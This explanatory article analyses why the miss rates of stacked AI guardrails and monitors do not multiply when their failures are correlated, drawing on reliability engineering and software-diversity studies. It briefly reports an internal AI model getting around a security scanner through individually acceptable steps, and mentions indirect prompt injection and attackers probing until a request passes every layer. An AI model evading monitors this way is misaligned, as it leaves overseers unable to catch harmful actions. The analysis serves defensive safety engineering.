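# Correlated failures in layered AI guardrails: why small miss rates do not multiply

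## Guardrail layers and the argument for multiplying their miss rates

Companies that run AI chatbots and agents usually use several safety checks in a row. One screens the user's request, another comes from the model's own training, and a third screens the answer. Each check is a guardrail layer, and together they form a stack. Every layer misses some harmful requests, so whoever runs the stack wants to know how often one gets past all of them. Testing each layer alone and multiplying the miss rates gives the right estimate if the layers fail independently. If their failures are correlated, meaning they tend to miss the same requests, the estimate is too low, sometimes by a large factor.

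### One request through the stack

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help breaking into someone else's email account. The first guardrail, an input filter, reads the request before the model does and either passes it on or stops it. Simple filters, called rule layers, compare the text with written patterns without using a model. Others use a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an input stage that strips out stray characters and corrects obvious typos before checking the text, and that rejects suspicious requests early.

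An input filter checks only the request. If the model later opens a document containing hidden hostile instructions (an indirect prompt injection), those instructions never pass through the filter. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, simulated this with assumed detection rates. In their simulation, the model alone lets through 80% of indirect injections, and adding an input filter lowers that only to 76%.

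The model itself is the next layer, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI tests this layer separately by attacking the model with the production safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model's release, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of adversarial cybersecurity prompts, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Some developers also add a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing text). When OpenAI's activation classifiers fire, the system pauses delivery of the text to the user while a separate check decides whether to block it.

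The output filter comes next and checks the answer. The answer provides evidence that the input filter lacked, since a vague or disguised request can still produce a plainly harmful reply. In OpenAI's current system, a fast classifier selects conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then checks only those. This is a cascade, in which a later layer examines only what an earlier one flagged, so its overall miss rate is calculated differently from the simple case below.

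An agent, a model that can run commands or operate other software, also needs a gate that checks each action. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, points out that an agent can delete a production database in a single call. The gates in Yang's study receive the text of the proposed action and return one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block, or review (a person decides). One gate is a rule layer of 174 patterns. The others are LLM judges, general chat models that Yang prompted to give a safety verdict.

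Gates of this kind can miss a problem spread across several steps. OpenAI describes an internal model that got around a security scanner through steps that could each look acceptable, and the company has since added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. For Astra, that monitoring runs alongside the agent instead of acting as a gate, and OpenAI acknowledges that a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes.

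### Misses, thresholds and false refusals

A miss is a harmful input, output or action that a layer lets through. The layer's miss rate is the share of harmful cases in a stated test set that it lets through, and it depends heavily on the test set. The rule layer that Yang measured missed 6.1% of the harmful actions in a collection its developers had used to patch it, and 52.9% in another from a domain its rules did not target. Research on attacks often reports an attack success rate instead, which is the share of attempts that obtain a harmful result. That rate also reflects the protected model's own refusals, so it is not the same as a filter's miss rate.

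*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) gives a small worked case. Its researchers sent 720 harmful prompts to a language model, first unprotected and then behind an input filter called Jev. The unprotected model answered 527 of them, or 73.2%. Jev stopped 698 before they reached the model, so its own miss rate was 22 in 720, about 3.1%. Of those 22 the model answered 17. The end-to-end failure rate, the share of harmful cases that get past the assembled stack, was therefore 2.4%. (The study counts answers, and some answers to a harmful prompt do no harm.)

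Jev also made the other kind of error, false refusals, by blocking 24 harmless prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt gets no answer, whether a filter blocked it or the model declined, because the difference doesn't matter to the user. Of its 100 harmless test prompts, the undefended model refused 8, and 26 went unanswered with a guard model in front. Keyword detectors can miscount refusals. In the Jev study, one recorded a refusal when the model had answered a question about pineapples joining political parties.

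Most model-based layers produce a score and block anything above a threshold that the operator picks. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign, a band it calls the "safety margin". After researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. Developers can also adjust in the other direction. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an update that cut the number of times the system handed a biology question to a weaker model by about 85%. A miss rate therefore applies to a layer only at a particular threshold, and a developer can usually lower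 it by refusing more requests.

### The product rule

In a veto stack any one layer can block, so harm passes only if every layer misses. A harmful case that all of them let through is a joint miss. Take three layers in such a stack, each with a miss rate of 5%, and send in 10,000 harmful requests. The first layer lets through 500. If the second misses 5% of those, 25 remain, and if the third misses 5% of the 25, the expected number left is 1.25. As a rate:

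0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%

That is one harmful request in 8,000. A single layer would have to catch 99.9875% of harmful requests to match it, and nobody knows how to build one that does so reliably against varied attacks. Building layers that catch 95% is a far more modest goal. Each further layer of the same quality divides the remaining risk by twenty, so a fourth would bring it to one in 160,000. The rule is also convenient because different teams or vendors can test their layers separately, on a few hundred cases each, and somebody can then calculate the combined rate. Measuring that rate directly is much harder, because at one joint miss per 8,000 harmful requests, a tester needs tens of thousands of requests to see more than a handful of misses.

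The calculation assumes that the layers are independent, meaning that knowing one layer missed a case does not change the chance that another misses it. For example, someone with an early flight might set two alarm clocks, each of which fails on one morning in a hundred. If one runs on a battery and the other from the wall, and nothing connects their faults, both fail on about one morning in 10,000. But if both are plugged into the same socket and only a power cut ever stops either, both fail on one morning in a hundred, and the second clock adds no protection. The power cut is a common cause, a shared condition that makes several safeguards fail at once. Each clock on its own is as reliable as before, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem.

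Multiplying miss rates sometimes gives about the right answer. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, multiplying the filter's 3.1% miss rate by the 73.2% rate at which the unprotected model answered harmful prompts predicts about 16 answered prompts out of 720, and the researchers counted 17. But even strong dependence between the two layers would have been hard to detect, because only 22 prompts got past the filter and the model answered most harmful prompts anyway.

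### Who relies on layering, and in what words

The idea that several imperfect barriers can do the work of one perfect barrier is much older than AI, and safety engineers call it defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of nuclear power plants, which need reliable normal operation but also surveillance and emergency plans in case it fails. The usual picture of defence in depth is the Swiss cheese model from accident research, which Dung and Mai credit to work James Reason published in 2000. Each protection is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up, though the model doesn't specify how often that happens.

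*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, also uses a Swiss cheese diagram. Its slices extend beyond guardrails and represent, in order, training methods, filters and classifiers at deployment, monitoring after release, and society's capacity to absorb harm. It says that "if one safeguard fails the others may still succeed", and that layering flawed techniques "can offer much stronger protection against risks". It does not quantify the gain, and it warns that attacks built to break each layer in turn can defeat several layers together.

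Developers describe their safeguards in much the same way. Anthropic says that none of Fable 5's safety mechanisms is perfect alone, but that the mechanisms "when combined make the model very difficult to misuse". In a later post, it calls its classifiers "one piece in a broader set of safeguards", alongside access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an approach that "layers" model refusals, safety classifiers and offline detection. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends combining detectors, which are probabilistic, with fixed limits on what the software can do, such as read-only access or a list of approved network destinations.

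All of these are claims that layers help, which is hard to dispute. If the other layers stay the same, adding another veto cannot let through a harmful case that the stack used to stop, though it may stop nothing new. OpenAI comes closest to claiming that its layers fail separately when it explains that it trains Astra's refusals on biological misuse apart from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training is a sensible way to pursue that goal, but it does not by itself establish that the layers miss different things.

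Multiplying miss rates is a much stronger step than saying that extra layers help, because it gives a figure for how much. Dung and Mai compare one safety technique that has a 0.01 probability of failure with ten techniques that each have a 0.1 probability. If the ten fail independently, and disaster requires all of them to fail, the probability of disaster is one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, it is 0.1, a billion times higher. The example shows how much the result depends on correlation, and Dung and Mai spend the rest of their paper examining which alignment techniques share failure modes. Their probabilities describe the failure of whole methods of making AI safe, whereas a guardrail's miss rate counts individual cases. The algebra is the same, but a tester can estimate a filter's miss rate from a thousand prompts and has no such test for whether a training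 method will fail on some future system.

In their book, Darapaneni and colleagues multiply miss rates for AI guardrails. Their model refuses 60% of direct attacks, their input filter stops 70% and their output filter stops 50%, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, of attacks get through. The rates are illustrative. With both filters in place, the simulated stack also blocks 4.9% of legitimate requests. They then explain that the independence assumption fails when layers come from the same model family or handle the same language badly. They still defend the arithmetic as a starting point because it exposes threats that only one layer can stop. In the simulation, requests for documents that the user has no right to see get past the model and both filters every time, and only access control on the documents stops them.

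Yang writes that stacked action gates rest on "a multiplication argument" and sets out to test it. In Yang's example, which uses measured rates, a rule layer that misses 13.4% and a judge that misses 10.5% should together miss about 1.4%. So the people who multiply miss rates in print mostly state the independence assumption with the result, and the developers quoted above do not multiply at all. The greater risk is that a reader will multiply two published miss rates without considering that assumption.

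What such a reader needs to know can be written down exactly. For any three layers A, B and C in a veto stack, independent or not, the probability of a joint miss is

P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B both missed)

The product rule replaces the second and third terms with the ordinary miss rates of B and C, which come from tests on harmful requests in general. Inside the stack, B's mistakes matter only on the 500 requests in 10,000 that A lets through, and C's only on those that B also lets through. B would catch 95% of those 500 only if they were, on average, as easy for it to catch as harmful requests in general.

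## The arithmetic of joint misses

Statisticians call the formula above the chain rule. For two layers, it uses only A's miss rate and B's miss rate on the cases A missed, but testing B on its own does not measure the second rate.

### Why B's ordinary miss rate is the wrong number

Suppose again that each layer misses 5%, so that A lets through 500 of 10,000 harmful requests and B also lets through 500. These totals say nothing about how far the two groups overlap. If 310 requests belong to both, the full count looks like this:

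| | B misses | B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 310 | 190 | 500 |
| A catches | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

B misses 62% of the requests that A missed (310 of 500) and 2% of those that A caught (190 of 9,500). Its overall miss rate of 5% is a weighted average of the two, with 95% of the weight on requests that A catches anyway. Only the 62% rate affects how many of A's misses also get past B. Multiplying 5% by 5% gives an expected 25 joint misses in 10,000 requests, but the actual number is 310.

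A larger test of B alone would estimate B's 5% overall miss rate more precisely, but it would not measure B's 62% miss rate on the requests that A misses. To measure that, the tester has to run B on A's misses, or run both layers on the same requests and record each verdict. A vendor who sells B usually can't run either test because they don't know what A will be.

Yang's measurements of action gates include one pair of guardrails with strongly correlated misses and one pair with nearly independent misses. On 560 harmful actions, counting a "review" verdict as a catch, two LLM judges each missed 10.5%, or about 59 actions. Multiplying their miss rates predicts about 6 joint misses, but Yang counted 29, so each judge missed roughly half of the actions the other missed. The rule layer missed about 75 actions, and one of the judges also missed 7 of those, or 9.3%. This is close to the judge's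 overall miss rate of 10.5%, so multiplying the overall rates gives a good estimate of joint misses for this pair.

### The phi coefficient

The phi coefficient, φ, expresses the overlap between two layers as a single number. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient, applied to two variables that equal 1 when a layer misses a case and 0 when it catches it. Call the two miss rates p₁ and p₂ and the joint miss rate P. Multiplying the two variables gives 1 only when both layers miss, so the average of their product is P, and their covariance is P − p₁p₂. A yes/no variable with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations:

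φ = (P − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Solving for P gives

P = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* takes this identity as its starting point for deciding when a stack of safeguards pays. The first term is the product rule and the second corrects it. When φ is 0 the correction disappears and multiplying is exact. For two layers that each miss 5%, the square root comes to 0.0475, which gives the following values:

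| φ | Joint miss rate | Share of A's misses that B also misses | Multiple of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.68% | 33.5% | 6.7 |
| 0.6 | 3.10% | 62% | 12.4 |
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 20 |

The count of 310 joint misses above is the row for φ = 0.6. Yang's two judges work out at about 0.43.

Correlations that would look weak in most fields can greatly increase the joint miss rate. For two layers that each miss 5%, the product rule predicts a joint miss rate of only 0.25%, so a φ of about 0.05 is enough to double it. For the same reason, at a given φ, the product rule's relative error grows as the layers get better. Two layers that each miss 1% should jointly miss 0.01% by the product rule, but at φ = 0.3 they miss 0.31%, about 31 times as much. They are still much safer than the 5% pair, which misses 1.68% at the same φ, about 7 times its predicted rate.

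The identity applies to two layers that evaluate the same input in parallel. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* points out that deployed layers run in sequence, so a layer that alters the prompt, for instance by adding text in front of it, changes the next layer's input. Like a miss rate, φ also depends on the test set and thresholds used.

### The highest and lowest possible joint miss rates

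A joint miss requires every layer to miss, so the joint miss rate cannot exceed the lowest miss rate of any single layer, regardless of how many layers there are or how strongly their misses are correlated. If two layers each have a 5% miss rate, the joint miss rate is at most 5%.

The joint miss rate can also fall below the product of the individual miss rates. In *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides on risk assessment, Rausand calls this negative dependence, meaning that one item is less likely to fail when the other has failed. Rausand's example is two machines that heat or shake each other. When one is down for repair, the other runs in better conditions and is less likely to break. A guardrail developer could try to create negative dependence by collecting the harmful requests that an LLM judge lets through and writing rules for exactly those. Yang's rule layer and judge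 had 7 joint misses against a prediction of about 8, but a difference of one could easily be chance.

If the two miss rates add up to less than 100%, the joint miss rate can in principle reach zero. For two layers with 5% miss rates, that happens at φ = −0.053, the lowest possible value. The scale is therefore lopsided, and a value of −0.05, which looks negligible, would mean that the layers almost never miss the same request.

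The top of the scale moves too. A φ of 1 requires both layers to miss exactly the same cases, and they cannot do that if one misses more cases than the other. Suppose A misses 5% and B misses 20%. Even if B misses everything that A misses, it also misses another 1,500 requests in 10,000 that A catches, and those disagreements hold the correlation down. Setting P equal to the smaller miss rate, p₁, in the formula for φ gives the ceiling:

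φ(max) = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

For this pair, the maximum possible φ is 0.46, at which B stops nothing that A lets through. Between two layers with 5% miss rates, the same φ would leave B catching about half of A's misses. Comparing raw φ values across pairs with different miss rates can therefore mislead, and Yang reports both the raw φ and φ as a fraction of its maximum.

### What a correlated layer still adds

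Someone who has just learned that two layers are correlated may conclude that one of them is useless, and this is usually wrong. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* writes the gain from adding B to A as

p₁ × (1 − B's miss rate on the cases A missed)

Adding B helps whenever it catches something A missed. In the worked example with φ = 0.6, B lowers the miss rate from 5% to 3.1%, so it stops another 190 of every 10,000 harmful requests. If the layers were independent, B would stop another 475. The actual benefit is therefore 40% of the benefit under independence, and for two layers with equal miss rates this fraction is always 1 − φ.

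Whether 190 is enough depends on how many false refusals B causes, how much money it costs and how much delay it adds. An operator who expected 475 may have accepted drawbacks that 190 does not justify.

### Three or more layers and the beta factor

With three layers, knowing φ for each pair is no longer enough to determine how often all three miss. If each layer misses 5% of harmful requests and φ is 0.6 for every pair, each pair jointly misses 3.1%. All three can miss anywhere from 1.2% to 3.1%, depending on how much the pairs' joint misses fall on the same requests. Even if every pair is independent, all three can miss anywhere from 0% to 0.25%, and the upper limit is twenty times the product of the three miss rates. A tester can measure all three layers together, which takes many harmful requests, or assume some structure behind the failures.

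Reliability engineers have long used the simple beta-factor model, which splits a component's failures into those that occur independently and those that come from a cause it shares with the other components. The beta factor, β, is the fraction that come from the shared cause. Rausand also describes it as the probability that a given component failure came from the shared cause. For example, two pressure sensors on a tank may each develop their own faults, but if both read the pressure through one pipe connection and solids plug it, neither can detect high pressure.

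Suppose 10% of each guardrail's 5% miss rate comes from a single shared cause, such as a style of disguise that defeats every layer in the stack. The shared cause then lets through 0.5% of harmful requests, and each layer misses a further 4.5% on its own. For three layers the joint miss rate is approximately

0.005 + 0.045 × 0.045 × 0.045 = 0.0051, or 0.51%

The product rule gives 0.0125%, so the true figure is about 41 times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, which further layers of the same kind do nothing about:

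| Layers | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate with β = 10% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.51% | 41 |
| 4 | 0.000625% | 0.50% | 801 |

If the layers failed independently, the fourth would cut the risk by a factor of twenty, but it cuts it by less than 2%. The correlation between any two of these layers is only about φ = 0.1, yet a tester who treated this as zero would underestimate the rate at which all four layers miss together by a factor of roughly 800.

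The model is too simple to represent a cause that disables only two of three components because, as Rausand notes, its shared cause makes every component fail at once. For example, a disguise could get past two language models but still trigger a rule layer. Rausand's slides also describe gas detectors in a room where the humidity rises. The humidity makes every detector more likely to fail, but they fail at different times, if at all. Harmful requests that are hard for every layer are more like the humidity than the plugged pipe, since each layer still has some chance of catching them.

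Rausand criticizes engineers for normally holding the total failure rate fixed when they use the model. When they reduce β, the calculation then counts the failures they have prevented as independent failures instead of removing them. This hardly matters for the three layers above, where halving the shared cause gives a joint miss rate of about 0.26% either way.

Industrial engineers commonly estimate β from a checklist. Rausand describes one from the safety standard IEC 61508 that has about 40 yes/no questions on topics such as physical separation, different technologies and separate maintenance staff. It gives a β between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units of a safety system, and between 1% and 10% for its sensors and for the devices that act, such as valves. The 10% in the example above is thus the most pessimistic value the checklist allows.

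A β of about 46% would account for the 29 joint misses by Yang's two judges. The comparison with industrial values is rough, because an industrial β usually describes equipment that stays broken until someone repairs it, whereas a guardrail can work normally and still miss a particular case. The 46% also does not show that the judges share a fault, since some actions may be harder for any judge to recognise. Still, a developer who borrowed a β from industrial practice would have badly underestimated how often these judges fail together.

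### What industrial safety asks before anyone multiplies

Engineers at chemical plants and oil platforms also rely on layers of protection, and they do multiply failure probabilities, usually through layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the example of a tank in which a valve closes unexpectedly about once a year and pressure builds up. When needed, an automatic shutdown fails one time in 100, and a mechanical relief valve fails one time in 10. Multiplying 1 per year by 0.01 and 0.1 gives one dangerous overpressure in 1,000 years. This is the product rule for guardrails with an added factor for how often trouble starts.

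Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) limits which layers an analyst may include in the multiplication. The plant's ordinary control system can count as a layer, but the analyst may credit it with stopping at most nine incidents in ten. If a fault in the control system started the incident, it gets no credit. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, treats a layer as independent only if someone can demonstrate that it has no potential for common cause failure with any other layer in the calculation. HSL (2016), the laboratory of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, warns that significant dependent failure violates LOPA's assumptions and that the method is poorly suited to complex systems.

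When one barrier depends on another, engineers can use the chain rule to calculate how often both fail. Lundteigen applies it to a fire. Firefighters fail to put out the fire 10% of the time if the fire detector works and 50% of the time if it fails. Suppose the detector fails in 1% of fires. The firefighters' overall failure rate is then 10.4%, and multiplying it by 1% wrongly suggests that both barriers fail in about 0.1% of fires. The chain rule multiplies 1% by 50%, the firefighters' failure rate when the detector fails, which gives 0.5%, nearly five times higher.

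The conditions for treating layers as independent appear in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems. A late draft of the first edition, IEC (1997), has five of them, and the systems must meet all five:

- They achieve the same result by totally different approaches.
- They use different types of equipment.
- They share no parts, services or support systems, such as a power supply, whose failure could make all of them fail dangerously.
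- They share no operating, maintenance or test procedures.
- They stand physically apart, so that a foreseeable failure of one does not affect the others.

If the systems fail to meet any condition, the engineers may treat them as independent only if an analysis shows that they are "sufficiently independent", meaning that the probability of a dependent failure is sufficiently low compared with the safety target for the whole. The companion standard for the process industry, IEC (2003), calls for a similar assessment of the layers' design and suggests questions such as whether the same thing could plug both the relief valves and the sensors.

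Both texts have newer editions, but the approach is still in use. *Rationale*, technical documentation from the chipmaker Microchip, lists different approaches, different equipment and no common parts or procedures as ways to achieve sufficient independence. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the third edition of its hardware part closed on November 13, 2026, and according to IEC (2026) that edition introduces requirements on common cause failures.

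Few guardrail stacks would pass on the five conditions alone. Two LLM judges that read the same text and return the same kind of verdict fail the first two. A rule layer and a judge do better, though a single team may well maintain both and test them on the same prompts. The remaining option is the analysis of sufficient independence, which is demanding when the target is low. Suppose three layers each miss 5% of harmful requests. To keep their joint miss rate within about twice the product of their individual rates, the shared cause must let through no more than 0.0125% of harmful requests. That is at most one in 400 of each layer's misses, a β of 0.25%, or half the lowest value on the checklist.

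Giving no credit to a layer that fails the test would also be an error. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo‐independent protection layers in risk analysis* (2015) argues that assuming independence may be too optimistic, while ignoring a dependent layer's partial protection is pessimistic. The chain rule avoids both errors if someone has measured the conditional miss rate.

Guardrails also face deliberate attacks, which these standards mostly leave aside. Beyond the hazard and risk analysis, the third edition of the hardware part sets no requirements for malicious action and refers engineers to separate security standards. A plugged pipe disables two sensors by accident, but a person attacking a chatbot can keep trying requests until one gets past every layer.

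## Why separately built layers miss the same hard cases

Two teams working separately, with different tools and data, can still build guardrails that miss the same requests, because some harmful requests are harder to recognise than others. This can happen even if the layers have no parts or faults in common. Software engineers worked this out in the 1980s while studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter compares the outputs. Supporters hoped that the programs would fail independently, which would make flight-control or reactor software far more reliable than any single team could make it.

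### How difficulty alone correlates misses

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, score each input by the share of programmers who, given the job, would write a program that fails on it. The guardrail equivalent is a case's difficulty, θ (theta), which is the share of the layers competent teams might have built that would miss it. This definition works even for rule layers, which give the same verdict on the same text every time, because a θ of 0.8 means that 80% of the possible layers would miss the case. A blunt request for malware might have a θ close to 0, while a request hidden in a long role-play, or written in a language that few layers saw in training, might have a θ above 0.5.

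Suppose that, on any one case, the layers fail independently, which is about the most that separate development could achieve. The chance that k layers all miss a case of difficulty θ is then θᵏ, so for that one case multiplying is correct. But an operator receives a mixture of cases, and the joint miss rate of the stack is the average of θᵏ over all of them, written E[θᵏ]. The product rule averages first and multiplies afterwards, which gives (E[θ])ᵏ. For two or more layers,

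E[θᵏ] ≥ (E[θ])ᵏ

and the two sides are equal only if every case is equally difficult. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality: θᵏ curves upward, so the hard cases raise the average by more than the easy cases lower it. With two layers, the gap is exactly the variance of the difficulty:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with a pair of similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. The two conditions are equally likely, so each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% that multiplying their overall rates would give. A tail on one coin is evidence that the 60% condition applies, which makes a tail on the other more likely even though neither coin affects the other.

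The gap can be much wider for guardrails. Suppose that 95% of harmful requests are easy, and that a typical layer misses 1% of them. The other 5% are hard, and a typical layer misses 81% of those. Its overall miss rate is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.81, or 5%, the same as in the earlier examples. Three such layers would handle 10,000 harmful requests like this:

| | Easy requests left | Hard requests left | Total left | Miss rate on what the layer received |
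|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any layer | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 | |
| After layer 1 | 95 | 405 | 500 | 5% |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 328 | 329 | 66% |
| After layer 3 | 0 | 266 | 266 | 81% |

The stack lets through 2.66%, about 213 times the 0.0125% expected from multiplying the layers' miss rates. Layers 1 and 2 are equally good, but layer 2 does worse because layer 1 has already removed nearly all the easy requests. Hard requests make up 81% of what layer 2 receives, compared with 5% of what layer 1 receives.

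From then on, each extra layer stops only about 19% of what reaches it. Ten layers still let through about 0.6% of requests, whereas the product rule predicts one in ten trillion. Reaching the 0.0125% that the product rule predicts for three layers would take 29. The beta-factor example in the previous section follows from the same formula, with θ equal to 1 for 0.5% of requests and about 4.5% for the rest. The joint miss rate in that example never falls below 0.5%, while the one here keeps falling slowly.

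A developer who wants a better stack therefore has to know which misses an improvement removes. Cutting each layer's miss rate on easy requests from 1% to 0.1% lowers its overall miss rate from 5% to about 4.15%. Cutting the miss rate on hard requests from 81% to 64% also lowers the overall rate to 4.15%, so tests of single layers would rate the two improvements as equal. But three layers together still let through 2.66% of requests after the improvement on easy requests, compared with 1.31% after the improvement on hard ones.

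Layers with low failure rates have the same problem. Eckhardt and Lee consider a hypothetical population of programs in which 99% of inputs cause no failures and no input causes more than 10% of the programs to fail. The average program fails on only 0.02% of inputs. By the formula above, two of these programs would fail together roughly 150 times as often as the product of their failure rates predicts. Eckhardt and Lee calculate that a majority vote among five programs would be about a hundred times as reliable as a single program, compared with more than a hundred thousand times if failures were independent.

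These results are averages over all the programs or layers that might have been built, and a particular pair can be far from the average. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) give a toy example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A program drawn at random fails 0.58% of the time, and two drawn independently both fail 0.37% of the time, about 110 times what multiplying their failure rates would give. But two of the four programs fail on exactly the same inputs, 0.85% of the time, while other pairs never fail together. An operator therefore has good reason to expect positive correlation between two layers that nobody has tested together, but can't tell from the theory how strong it will be.

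Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence between versions rather than assume it. They note that Airbus used separately written software in its A320, A330 and A340 airliners, but that the aircraft's certification did not rely on this diversity. Airbus treated it as an extra reason for confidence and did not claim a failure rate calculated by multiplying the versions' individual rates. The AI developers quoted earlier describe their layers in a similar way.

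### When layers find different cases hard

The calculation so far uses the same θ for every layer, as if they all came from one population, but a rule layer and an LLM judge clearly do not. The rules may miss a harmful command in scrambled spelling that the judge easily detects, and the judge may accept a plausible excuse that has no effect on the rules.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that teams develop by different methods. Each method gets its own difficulty function. If a case has difficulty θ_A for layers of kind A and θ_B for layers of kind B, the joint miss rate of one layer of each kind is

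E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both kinds, and it equals the variance above if the two difficulty functions are identical. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, and the pair then misses the same case less often than it would if the misses were independent.

Take two kinds of layer that each miss 81% of their own hard cases and 1% of everything else, with 5% of harmful requests hard for each. The joint miss rate depends on how many cases are hard for both:

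| Share of A's hard cases that are also hard for B | Joint miss rate | Multiple of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.09% | 0.36 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1 |
| 50% | 1.69% | 6.8 |
| 100% | 3.29% | 13.2 |

Multiplying the two layers' miss rates gives the exact joint miss rate when 5% of A's hard cases are also hard for B, because those cases are then no harder for B than requests in general. An overlap of about 13% doubles the joint miss rate. Two layers can therefore have mostly different weaknesses and still fail together several times as often as multiplying their miss rates would indicate.

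The covariance is also zero if one layer is equally likely to miss every harmful request. Ghanem (2026) points this out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* while applying the formula to AI models that write software and AI models that check it. For example, a reviewer who never makes a mistake but examines only a random 34% of requests misses 66% of harmful requests, however hard they are. Behind a layer of kind A, this reviewer would bring the joint miss rate down to about 3.3%. A second layer of kind A would achieve the same joint rate, although the reviewer's own miss rate is about thirteen times that layer's 5%.

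Mixing methods is usually a good choice. Whatever the covariance, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an AA pair and a BB pair, because θ_A θ_B is never more than (θ_A² + θ_B²)/2. Littlewood and Miller also proved that if five versions come from three equally good methods, and the system fails only when all five fail, it is better to divide them two, two and one than three, one and one. But methods are seldom equally good. Littlewood and colleagues warn that if B is much less reliable than A, an AB pair can be worse than an AA pair, even if A and B have very different weaknesses.

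They also doubt that anyone can count on a negative covariance, and say it may be "little more than an interesting mathematical curiosity". Littlewood and Miller found one in data from an experiment in which researchers had deliberately planted errors in programs, a case the later review calls rather contrived. The correlation was positive in data from programs that students had written normally.

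### The 27 programs of Knight and Leveson

Those student programs came from the best-known test of independence in software, which Knight and Leveson reported in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each worked alone to write a Pascal program from the same specification, which came from an aerospace company. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, check fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile.

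Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson drew a different 200 for each one, so that a common test would not filter the same faults out of every program. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a separate reference program. A program failed a case if any of its 241 output values was wrong.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 cases, just under 1%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. On two of those cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs written at different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program 936 times, and they shared 325 of those failures, when chance alone would produce about two.

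The published counts also show how well these programs would have worked if a system failed only when all of its programs did, as in a veto stack. Averaged over every possible pair and trio, the figures are:

| Programs that must all fail | Observed failures per million cases | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 702 | 702 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.00016 |

Adding a second program reduced failures by a factor of 54, but the product rule predicts a factor of about 1,900. Adding a third reduced them by a further factor of 12, instead of the predicted factor of about 2,300. For trios, the product rule underestimates the failure rate by a factor of roughly 7,000, even though no program in the experiment failed on more than 1% of cases.

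Some evidence suggests that difficulty is the reason. Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, and the answers were surprisingly similar. Several students also made the same mistakes. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them and check whether it is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of those two possibilities. Because the surrounding code differed, this fault caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another, but whenever the second failed, so did the first.

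Knight and Leveson later found that many other joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the two programs, but happened to affect the same inputs. The same could happen with guardrails. One layer might miss a long request because it reads only the beginning, while another misses it because the harmful part is a small share of the whole. Finding that two layers have different weaknesses therefore doesn't show that they miss different requests.

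### The objections and the reply

The result annoyed supporters of N-version programming, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students. About five years after first presenting the experiment, Knight and Leveson quoted and answered the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

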